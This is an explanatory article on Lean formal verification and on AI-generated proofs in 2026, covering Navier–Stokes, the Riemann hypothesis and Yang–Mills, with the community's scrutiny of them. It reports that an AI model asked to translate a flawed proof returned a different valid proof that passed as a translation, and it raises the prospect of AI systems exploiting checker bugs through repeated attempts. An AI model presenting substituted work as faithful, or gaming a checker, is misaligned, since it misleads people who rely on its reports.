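| `exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩` | Offers k + m as the required number. `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, then proves that a + b = 2(k + m). |

The formal statement consists of the theorem's name, assumptions and conclusion. Lean converts the proof into one long expression and passes it to the kernel, the small program that checks it. In that expression, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Whenever the proof uses such a function, the kernel works out what the input proves and compares it with A, replacing defined terms with their definitions where necessary. If any comparison fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

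The kernel checks the arithmetic proof that `omega` produces, so a bug in `omega` could not make a false theorem pass. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel will reject all of a model's wrong attempts, even if there are thousands.

Proofs start from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean users have built, needs three besides Lean's basic rules. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing a member from any nonempty collection. The third makes equivalent things equal once they are sorted into classes, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

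The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. If a writer puts the word `sorry` in place of a missing step, Lean gives only a warning, but the list then includes an extra axiom. The list also shows whether someone has declared the theorem itself as an axiom.

### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program, so it could have bugs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that Lean has had some. An AI system that keeps trying until a proof passes might be more likely than a person to stumble on one. To guard against such bugs, programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. A flaw in Lean's rules would affect them all, but in 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that an earlier version of the rules is free of contradictions, provided that standard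 set theory with some extra assumptions about infinite sets is too.

Definitions are a more likely source of trouble. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and an old conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of them. Someone might write it in Lean like this, where `∧` means "and":

```
def gap (p q : Nat) : Nat := p - q

theorem twin_primes (N : Nat) : ∃ p q, N < p ∧ N < q ∧
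    Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ gap p q ≤ 2
```

In words, the theorem states that beyond any number N there are two different primes with a gap of at most 2. But Lean's natural numbers do not include negative ones, so it evaluates 11 − 101 as 0. To prove the theorem, take any prime p above N and any larger prime q. Lean evaluates p − q as 0, which is at most 2. This needs only Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, which would use no unusual axioms. The theorem is true, but it does not show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

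Testing the definition on an example, such as 11 and 101, would reveal the mistake. People have used Mathlib's main definitions in thousands of proofs, where an error would probably have shown up, but a definition written for a single proof has not been tested in this way. Olum risked a similar mistake when he defined faster-than-light travel, and a proof assistant could not have detected it.

Finally, someone has to compare the formal statement with the theorem announced in words. Lean files can introduce their own notation, so a line that looks like the announced theorem may mean something else. To prevent this, people write the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and a tool such as Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. A person still has to read the separate file and check that it states the right theorem. Douglas, Gross and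 colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem for OpenAI's claim about the theory of gluons was at first slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced.

### From four colours to Kepler's oranges

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. It was the first famous theorem whose proof relied on a computer. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to confirm that each arrangement could be swapped for a smaller one, so no such smallest map could exist. Many mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could check the computer's work by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof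 covering both the reasoning and the computation, using a proof assistant called Coq.

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that included about 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. Hales then set out to remove the doubt with a formal proof, which he and a large team finished in August 2014 after more than a decade.

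Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formal proofs were "excruciatingly tedious" to write until very recently. Language models now do most of this work, and OpenAI's took 17 hours to formalise its result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

### Ten proofs in August

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI sent the proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a 19-page companion paper explaining it. On 1 August the company published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The results fill 249 pages. According to OpenAI, nobody had improved the main result on any of these problems for at least a decade.

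One of the ten is Ehrhart's volume conjecture. If a shape without dents on graph paper has its balance point on a grid point and no other grid point inside it, its area is at most 4.5 squares. Eugène Ehrhart conjectured that the limit in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, and OpenAI's model proved it for every n. To check that the Lean theorem states this conjecture, a reader has to check how the code expresses "balance point", "inside" and "volume", but doesn't have to follow the proof.

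OpenAI made this easier by listing the twelve main formal statements with the file that contains each one. According to noze, the main files contain no `sorry` and no added axioms. OpenAI's list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so at that point only AI agents had reviewed the work. Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, without internet access, and reported that it had solved five of them in a day. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he could tell, only one of the five proofs used essentially the same argument as OpenAI's. A result is less likely to be wrong when it has been proved in different ways.

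Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the number of problems the model failed on. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that the model failed on other major problems. These omissions don't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but without the number of failures, readers cannot tell how often the model succeeds.

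### What OpenAI proved about fluids

On 8 September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to predict how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and an external force f. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

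In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | External force | What it asserts | After OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | A smooth solution always exists | Open |
| B | Repeats like a tiled floor | None | A smooth solution always exists | Open |
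| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time | Lean proof |
| D | Repeats like a tiled floor | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts for all time | Lean proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. The company's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its formal theorems in the same terms, for every positive viscosity. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) confirms that the unforced statements, A and B, remained open. Statement C explicitly allows an external force, so the result's use of one fits the prize's wording, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions this. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

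It is possible to choose a flow first and then calculate the force it would need, much as Alcubierre chose his spacetime and then calculated the matter it would need. It is hard to keep that force smooth while the flow's speed grows without limit. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. Its acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this strategy over several years for related equations, with rougher forces. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the solution in 88 hours.

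The fluid's speed in these equations passes the speed of light as it grows toward infinity. The equations come from Newton's laws and contain no light-speed limit, so they stop describing a real fluid before that point. The result doesn't suggest that anything real can travel faster than light.

### A formal proof that does not follow the paper

OpenAI published an ordinary paper about this result alongside the Lean code. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. That is a fair description of the theorem, but it doesn't extend to the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code doesn't follow the paper's argument.

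The researchers illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the faulty proof was right.

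When an AI system translates a proof into code for the proof checker Lean, it can easily end up with a different proof, because it keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If the original contains a mistake, the system has to find a different proof to succeed.

One step in the Navier–Stokes paper solves an equation for an unknown function, given a known function F. The paper limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives, which measure how fast it varies, using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean code needs the first m + 5. The code also proves a different limit, by a different method, in the step that limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region.

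Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. Needing one more derivative is unlikely to matter for the theorem, because F has derivatives of every order. But it would matter to a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere, since Lean has not checked that estimate. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

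Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the ambiguities is harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether programs stop. People can still compare a particular paper with a particular file, as the researchers did.

The same gap appeared in August, in a problem open since 1947. Alpöge and Claude found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found their paper of nearly 100 pages so badly written that it would take a while to check. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, which made specialists confident that it is true, but they had only begun to work out how his formal proof relates to the paper. Human checking can also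 fail. Mathematicians now think an influential 1996 paper was wrong to claim that no such structure exists.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from one of its internal models. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the company said that they solved or made significant progress on hundreds of open problems. How hard a manuscript is to check depends largely on whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, readers can check the formal statement and decide how much of the paper they need to read. Otherwise somebody has to follow the argument, and Scientific American reports that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

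The release included progress on the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* lists that progress among the release's major findings.

### What is confirmed about the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 he conjectured that all these other points have a real part of ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth formula.

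Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there. Excluding 1 makes that value irrelevant. Mathlib's definition of ζ is complicated, but Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the sum above whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so this definition is much safer than the one in the twin-prime example.

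Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and two separately written kernels accepted the whole proof. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, but by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and the communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

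| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, using several independent kernels |
| The same holds for a wider family of functions (the generalised hypothesis) | Claimed by Alpöge, and outside the communities' certificate |
| The method extends further still (the extended hypothesis) | Alpöge expects this but has not proved it |
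| A proof that people can read | Not available |
| Clay Institute's million-dollar prize | Undecided |

The certificate makes an error in the first claim very unlikely. The proof would be wrong only if it exploited a flaw shared by several kernels, or if Mathlib's definition contained a mistake that all the specialists had missed. Readers can assess both possibilities without trusting Anthropic, which had floated on the stock market the day before the announcement.

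Alpöge said he had yet to master all the mathematics in the proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he guided Claude to a promising approach and it then "far outpaced" him. He also remarked that a written version would fill 250,000 pages, which many people took literally, but in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* he says he was joking. He admits there that the code is "full of garbage", though it compiles. He expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

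The Clay Institute normally requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding a prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies.

### What mathematicians ask of the laboratories

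Mathematicians had set out their demands before most of these results appeared. A working group drew up the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June and more than 2,600 people have signed. It warns that AI systems can produce plausible but wrong arguments, and that formal proofs don't remove the danger, because it is hard to translate between the code and what people mean. It asks authors to disclose the tools they used, credit earlier work and take responsibility for every result. It also asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, and suggests they might require people to describe the main arguments of machine-made proofs. It says companies should meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another.

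According to the declaration, companies care about mathematics because they can train their models on vast numbers of automatically checked problems and hope the skill will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. They gain little from explaining a proof once it has passed the check.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that, apart from confidentiality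 requirements, they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public.

OpenAI has followed some of this advice. It released its October manuscripts with procedures for corrections and citations, and said that AGMAI was helping it develop good practice. But AGMAI had begun its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. AGMAI's reason, the Indian Express reports, was that companies with private models could get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier system. AHM rejected OpenAI's release as "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

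Lean does much more to show that a proof is correct than to explain it. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, said that the companies were doing only part of the job. Many others there complained about papers that people can barely follow and about results that companies keep secret. Two days earlier, a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted AGMAI's request that OpenAI publish its proof about gluons immediately. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version. That version was now complete, but the company had left the decision on publishing to a committee of five physicists.

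## The Yang–Mills proof of 2026: five physicists check a machine's theorem

The committee of five physicists had to judge a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that the Standard Model uses for all three of its forces. An OpenAI model had written the proof as 1,147 pages of prose, and OpenAI then had it turned into about a million lines of Lean code. The committee accepted the theorem about two weeks after OpenAI announced it, but its members said they did not fully understand the prose.

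### A force that acts on its own carriers

Yang–Mills theory grew out of a feature of electromagnetism. In quantum mechanics, an electron's state includes an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial. Turning every dial by the same angle has no measurable effect. Turning the dials by different angles in different places changes the equations, unless they also contain a field that specifies how to compare the dials at neighbouring points. That field behaves exactly like the electromagnetic field, so the electromagnetic force follows from the symmetry of the equations under such turns.

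Chen Ning Yang wanted to derive the nuclear force in the same way. In 1953 he shared an office with Robert Mills at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, and together they replaced the dial's single angle with rotations whose order matters. (Tip a book forwards and then turn it to the left, and it ends up facing a different way than if you turn it first.) The strength of their field in the plane of directions 1 and 2 is

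F₁₂ = ∂A₂/∂x₁ − ∂A₁/∂x₂ + g(A₁A₂ − A₂A₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ describe how to compare neighbouring points in each direction, and g sets the strength of the force. In electromagnetism the As are ordinary numbers, so A₁A₂ equals A₂A₁ and the last term is zero. In Yang–Mills theory they are matrices, and the term remains. The field's energy depends on the square of F, so it also contains products of three and four As. These products describe the field's particles acting directly on one another, as gluons do and photons do not.

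When Yang presented the idea in Princeton in February 1954, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli asked him what mass the field had, and Yang could not answer. Massless carriers, like photons, produce forces that reach any distance, while the nuclear forces die out within a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre). Yang and Mills published the theory that October without having answered the question.

Physicists later found a different answer for each nuclear force. The Higgs field, which theorists proposed in 1964, gives the W and Z particles their mass and so limits the range of the weak force. Gluons have no mass, but they apparently cannot travel alone. In a world of pure gluons, the lightest possible particle would be a lump of them bound together, and the mass of that lump is called the mass gap. Computer simulations strongly support its existence, but nobody has proved it. The same binding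 energy gives ordinary matter most of its mass. The quarks' own masses make up only about 1% of a proton's mass, and nearly all the rest is the energy of the quarks and gluons inside it.

### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for half a century, and its predictions match experiments very closely. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons explains that those predictions come from approximations and simulations. Nobody had shown that an exact theory lay behind them.

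To predict a measurement, physicists average over every form the field could take. They treat time as a fourth direction of space and give each form a weight e⁻ˢ, where S adds up the square of the field's strength over all of spacetime. The difficulty is that a field has values at infinitely many points, and the ordinary definition of an average does not cover that case.

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson avoided the problem by replacing spacetime with a grid of points in a box. A grid with 64 points in each of the four directions has about 17 million points. Four links start from each point, and eight numbers describe the gluon field on each link, so one form of the field is a list of about 540 million numbers. An average over all such lists is hard to compute but well defined.

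As far as anyone knows, real spacetime is not a grid in a box. To construct the exact theory, mathematicians have to show that the averages converge as the grid's spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows to infinite size. The strength g has to change as the spacing shrinks. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and separately David Politzer, discovered that the force between quarks weakens at short distances. For gluons, each halving of a fine grid's spacing therefore adds about 0.1 to 1/g².

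In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, made much progress on the problem of the grid's spacing. He replaced small blocks of the grid with their averages, repeated this on the resulting coarser grid, and kept the errors under control at every step, however fine the original grid was. But he worked in a box of fixed size and did not complete the construction. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's proof builds on his techniques. In the same article, Edward Witten, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, says that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

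The limit also has to be a quantum theory, which mathematicians test with axioms. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader wrote a widely used list. One axiom requires the theory to look the same in every direction, which a grid does not. Another ensures that no probability is negative. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *Formalization of QFT?* that physicists have no single accepted definition of a quantum field theory. For example, a popular version of the axioms was made for a much simpler kind of field than the gluon field.

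Witten and Arthur Jaffe, of Harvard, wrote the official description of the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize problem. Winning the prize requires proving both that Yang–Mills theory exists in ordinary, infinite spacetime and that it has a mass gap.

### The announcement

According to OpenAI's announcement, which Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), on 9 September 2026 the company's models produced a prose proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, and on 18 September they produced one for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons. The company waited for a Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof, which was complete on 16 October, and announced the results on 26 October.

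That day, OpenAI published its models' work on the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and on a conjecture about the speed of algorithms. But Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company let an outside group decide when to release the physics results. The group would also have to make sure the results credited the researchers whose ideas the models had used. OpenAI said it would claim no academic credit itself.

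Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for the 1973 discovery, chairs the group. He is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, and KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group's task as interpreting the AI result. He recruited Jaffe, Michael Douglas of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. According to 4gravitons, Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories rigorous, and Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. Klebanov and Nekrasov are mathematically skilled physicists without an obvious connection to the problem. Woit thought the five an odd choice, since Jaffe was the only one expert in constructing such theories.

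OpenAI had competition from Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who had been posting their own AI-assisted work on the problem, including a manuscript of about a thousand pages on Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions instead of four. They also say they have a four-dimensional proof, but it is tens of thousands of pages long and nobody has checked it.

### What the committee checked

The committee started with the Lean proof rather than the 1,147 pages. In their statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were concentrating on the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons alone. They wanted to know whether its definitions and formal statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the prose. Lean's kernel had already checked the steps from the definitions to the theorem.

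On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published the code with their assessment. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests of their own, and the submission passed them.

That statement does not describe the tests, but we can see how a formal theorem about this subject could fall short. The table shows three made-up theorems as illustrations.

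| What the theorem asserts | What else would make it true |
|---|---|
| Some quantum theory satisfies the axioms | A theory of particles that never interact |
| Some limit of the grid theory satisfies the axioms | A limit in which the interaction has faded to nothing |
| Some limit of the grid theory satisfies the axioms, and its particles interact | Possibly several different limits, some without a mass gap |

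The fading in the second row is a real danger. Woit notes that mathematicians have proved it happens in four dimensions for a simpler kind of field. The particles of that field can interact on any grid, but they pass through one another once the spacing reaches zero.

A test for this can be simple. When particles do not interact, the random fluctuations of the simplest fields follow a bell curve, and for a bell curve centred on zero the average of the fourth power is exactly three times the square of the average of the second power. Proving that these two quantities differ in the limit shows that some interaction has survived. A commenter on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* adds that one would still have to show that the surviving theory is Yang–Mills theory, and there seems to be no standard list of checks for that.

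The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction depends on. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so catching this kind of problem takes people who know the literature.

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A quantum theory of gluons alone exists | Lean proof, which the committee accepts |
| That theory is Yang–Mills theory | Passed the committee's stronger tests |
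| The limit of an infinitely large box is unique | Not proved |
| The theory has a mass gap | Not proved |
| Theories with quarks, and a "completion of the Standard Model" | Claimed by OpenAI, and the committee has not finished assessing them |

### Whether this is the existence the prize asks for

Woit argues that OpenAI has not solved even the existence half of the problem. He bases this on a sentence in Jaffe and Witten's official description, which does not count "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms.

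Compactness is a way of proving that a limit exists without finding it. Take the sequence 1.1, −1.1, 1.01, −1.01, 1.001, −1.001 and so on. Every term lies between −2 and 2, and a theorem guarantees that any infinite sequence confined between two numbers has a subsequence that settles down to some number. Here one subsequence tends to 1 and another to −1, but the theorem doesn't determine how many such numbers there are or what they are. A proof of this kind for a quantum theory could show that the averages on ever larger and finer grids have a limit, while leaving open whether they have others.

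That could matter physically. When iron cools in a weak magnetic field, the field's direction determines which way the iron is magnetised, even after the field is gone. A mathematician who modelled ever larger blocks of iron could get either direction, depending on the conditions at the edges. Physicists don't expect gluons to behave like this, because of the mass gap. If the gap is about 1.7 GeV, as simulations indicate, the influence of the box's edge shrinks by a factor of around 5,500 with each femtometre from the edge. So the two things missing from OpenAI's theorem are closely related, and a proof of a gap that held in boxes of every size would do much to show that the limit is unique.

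According to HeadTopics, the paper accompanying the code notes that it proves neither uniqueness nor a mass gap. The two sides therefore agree about what is missing, but disagree about whether the properties the committee tested are enough to keep the result out of the category that Jaffe and Witten excluded. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and sits on the committee, which accepted the existence claim after he and the other members examined the code. That is evidence against Woit's reading, but it isn't decisive, since the exclusion's wording gives the mass gap as an example of what a solution should establish. The dispute doesn't affect the prize money, because the prize requires proof of both existence and a mass gap.

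In Mint, Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone" but thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work. He would value a proof of the mass gap more, because it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. He guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off", since the AI had Balaban's work to build on when proving existence and has nothing comparable for the gap.

Existing proofs of a mass gap are hard to extend. The *lgt* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes an earlier project by Douglas that proves a gap for a Yang–Mills theory on a grid when the force is strong. Distant parts of the grid then barely influence each other, which makes the gap fairly easy to prove. But shrinking the grid spacing to zero requires a weak force, as Gross discovered, and the method does not work when the force is weak.

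### The "completion of the Standard Model"

OpenAI's announcement also claimed proofs for QCD and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Physicists did not learn what these phrases meant until 25 November. Woit describes the manuscript in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The title refers to the committee, which called itself the Shepherding Committee.

Besides pure Yang–Mills theory, the manuscript covers gluons with quarks and also SU(5), a theory named after the rotations it uses. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed SU(5) in 1974 to unify the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. It is the simplest theory that does so, and early proton-decay experiments ruled it out.

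There is still a mathematical reason to choose SU(5). The part of the Standard Model that includes electromagnetism gets stronger at short distances, so shrinking the grid probably does not lead to an interacting theory. In SU(5), all three forces are parts of a single force that gets weaker at short distances, like the strong force. Before the release, Woit guessed in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* that OpenAI had chosen SU(5) to avoid this problem.

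Woit objects that the manuscript's SU(5) theory contains no Higgs field. Without one, or something that does the same job, the single force never separates into the three that physicists observe, and the W and Z particles have no mass. He calls OpenAI's description of the theory fraudulent. The manuscript cannot show whether OpenAI meant to deceive, but his point about the physics is strong. A theory with one unified force and no Higgs particle does not complete the Standard Model in any sense a particle physicist would recognise.

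The mathematics could still be valuable, because SU(5) treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as the weak force does, and physicists have struggled for decades to put theories like that on a grid. It is unknown whether OpenAI's model has succeeded. Woit describes the committee's assessments of this part and of the QCD part as highly incomplete. He adds that the QCD part does not address what physicists most want to derive, such as why quarks never appear alone and why the particles called pions are so light.

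### A month of secrecy

OpenAI's claim was public from 26 October, but the code came out after 15 days and the prose after 30. According to Hindustan Times, the committee had said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, had asked for immediate publication.

Woit argues that the delay let a misleading announcement stand while the people best able to challenge it had nothing to examine. He also thinks the delay achieved little, because within hours of the code's release other groups had set AI agents to work out explanations of it, which they posted online. He is also suspicious of the setting. KITP hosted a workshop on AI and physics that ended three days before the announcement, and all six organisers worked for OpenAI, one as an employee and five as visiting scientists. One of them, Nathaniel Craig, told the participants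 that it was not an OpenAI programme. In *Getting Access*, Woit also complains about which physicists get the best models.

These connections matter little for the theorem, since anyone can now run the code and read the formal statement, but they matter more for decisions that no program can check, such as what to release, when to release it, and how to describe it.

Douglas and colleagues replied on 25 November that OpenAI had approached them with an important claim they had not asked for, and that they thought they should check it before passing it on, as they would for anyone. They said the check was worthwhile because it turned up the weak theorem and the missing credit. They compared a short, fixed delay to the few days that moderators at the preprint server arXiv hold new papers.

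The comparison does not quite fit because, as another commenter on Woit's blog replied, arXiv's moderators do not publish a paper's title and abstract while they hold back the paper itself. The committee was right that readers need an account of what a theorem establishes, especially when its wording is in question. But it could have published the material on 26 October with a warning that nobody had assessed it.

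It did something close to that in the end. Its members wrote that a group should not set the policy it applies, and that physicists should settle it in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. Until then they will not delay anything. They released all the remaining material as they had received it, marked it as unassessed, and listed the problems they already knew of. They have also offered to look at other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and have received several submissions, but do not promise to review them all.

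### Accepting a theorem without following its proof

The committee did not understand the proof, but they could still check what it proved. They had to read the definitions and the formal statement, a tiny fraction of the million lines, and decide whether these expressed what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. For that they needed to know the subject well. They first found that the statement fell short, and they could fix it without changing the proof.

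This was harder than for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. 4gravitons had expected Yang–Mills to take AI longer because the problem seemed partly social. Someone would have to convince people in a field full of competing assumptions that a particular construction solved it. He now thinks he was probably wrong, but the continuing argument over weak existence suggests he was at least partly right. That argument is about what "exists" means, and more computing would not resolve it.

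A mathematician who wants to extend the proof to the mass gap will need the intermediate steps of the written version. Lean has checked those steps only where the code follows the prose, and in the Navier–Stokes proof the code did not always follow it. For now, physicists have what Vishnu Jejjala, of the University of the Witwatersrand, calls certainty without clarity. Douglas and colleagues plan to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help people understand the work.

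Jejjala adds that Yang–Mills was a favourable case for a machine, because the theory was known and a strategy already existed. Quantum gravity has neither a known theory nor an existing strategy, and there is no agreed statement for a computer to check.

We learn very little about nature from the theorem. Experiments had already confirmed the predictions of Yang–Mills theory, and a failed proof would not have changed that. The theory that the committee checked describes a universe of gluons without quarks, so it contains no protons or atoms. The theorem matters mainly to mathematics. When Jaffe and Witten described the problem, nobody knew of any interacting theory in four dimensions that satisfied a reasonable set of axioms for combining quantum mechanics with relativity. If OpenAI's limit satisfies all of them, it is the first. The standard axioms imply that a measurement cannot influence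 anything outside its own light cone, so a theory that satisfies them does not allow faster-than-light signals.

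## Checking answers about nature: questioning, prediction and experiment

None of the five physicists wrote the Yang–Mills proof or fully followed it, yet they could check what it established, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that 7,907 × 7,919 = 62,615,533, but someone who starts with 62,615,533 and divides it by each prime in turn won't find a factor until the 999th. The difference grows with longer numbers. In 2020, a team of computer scientists split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, which took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply those primes back together in a fraction of a millisecond.

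### Questions with a secret coin

Some claims have no known short proof that a person could check in this way. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, like a map of airports and routes. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A machine can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names, which a person can check line by line. To show that they are not isomorphic, it would have to rule out every renaming, and a graph with 50 dots has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them. Nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

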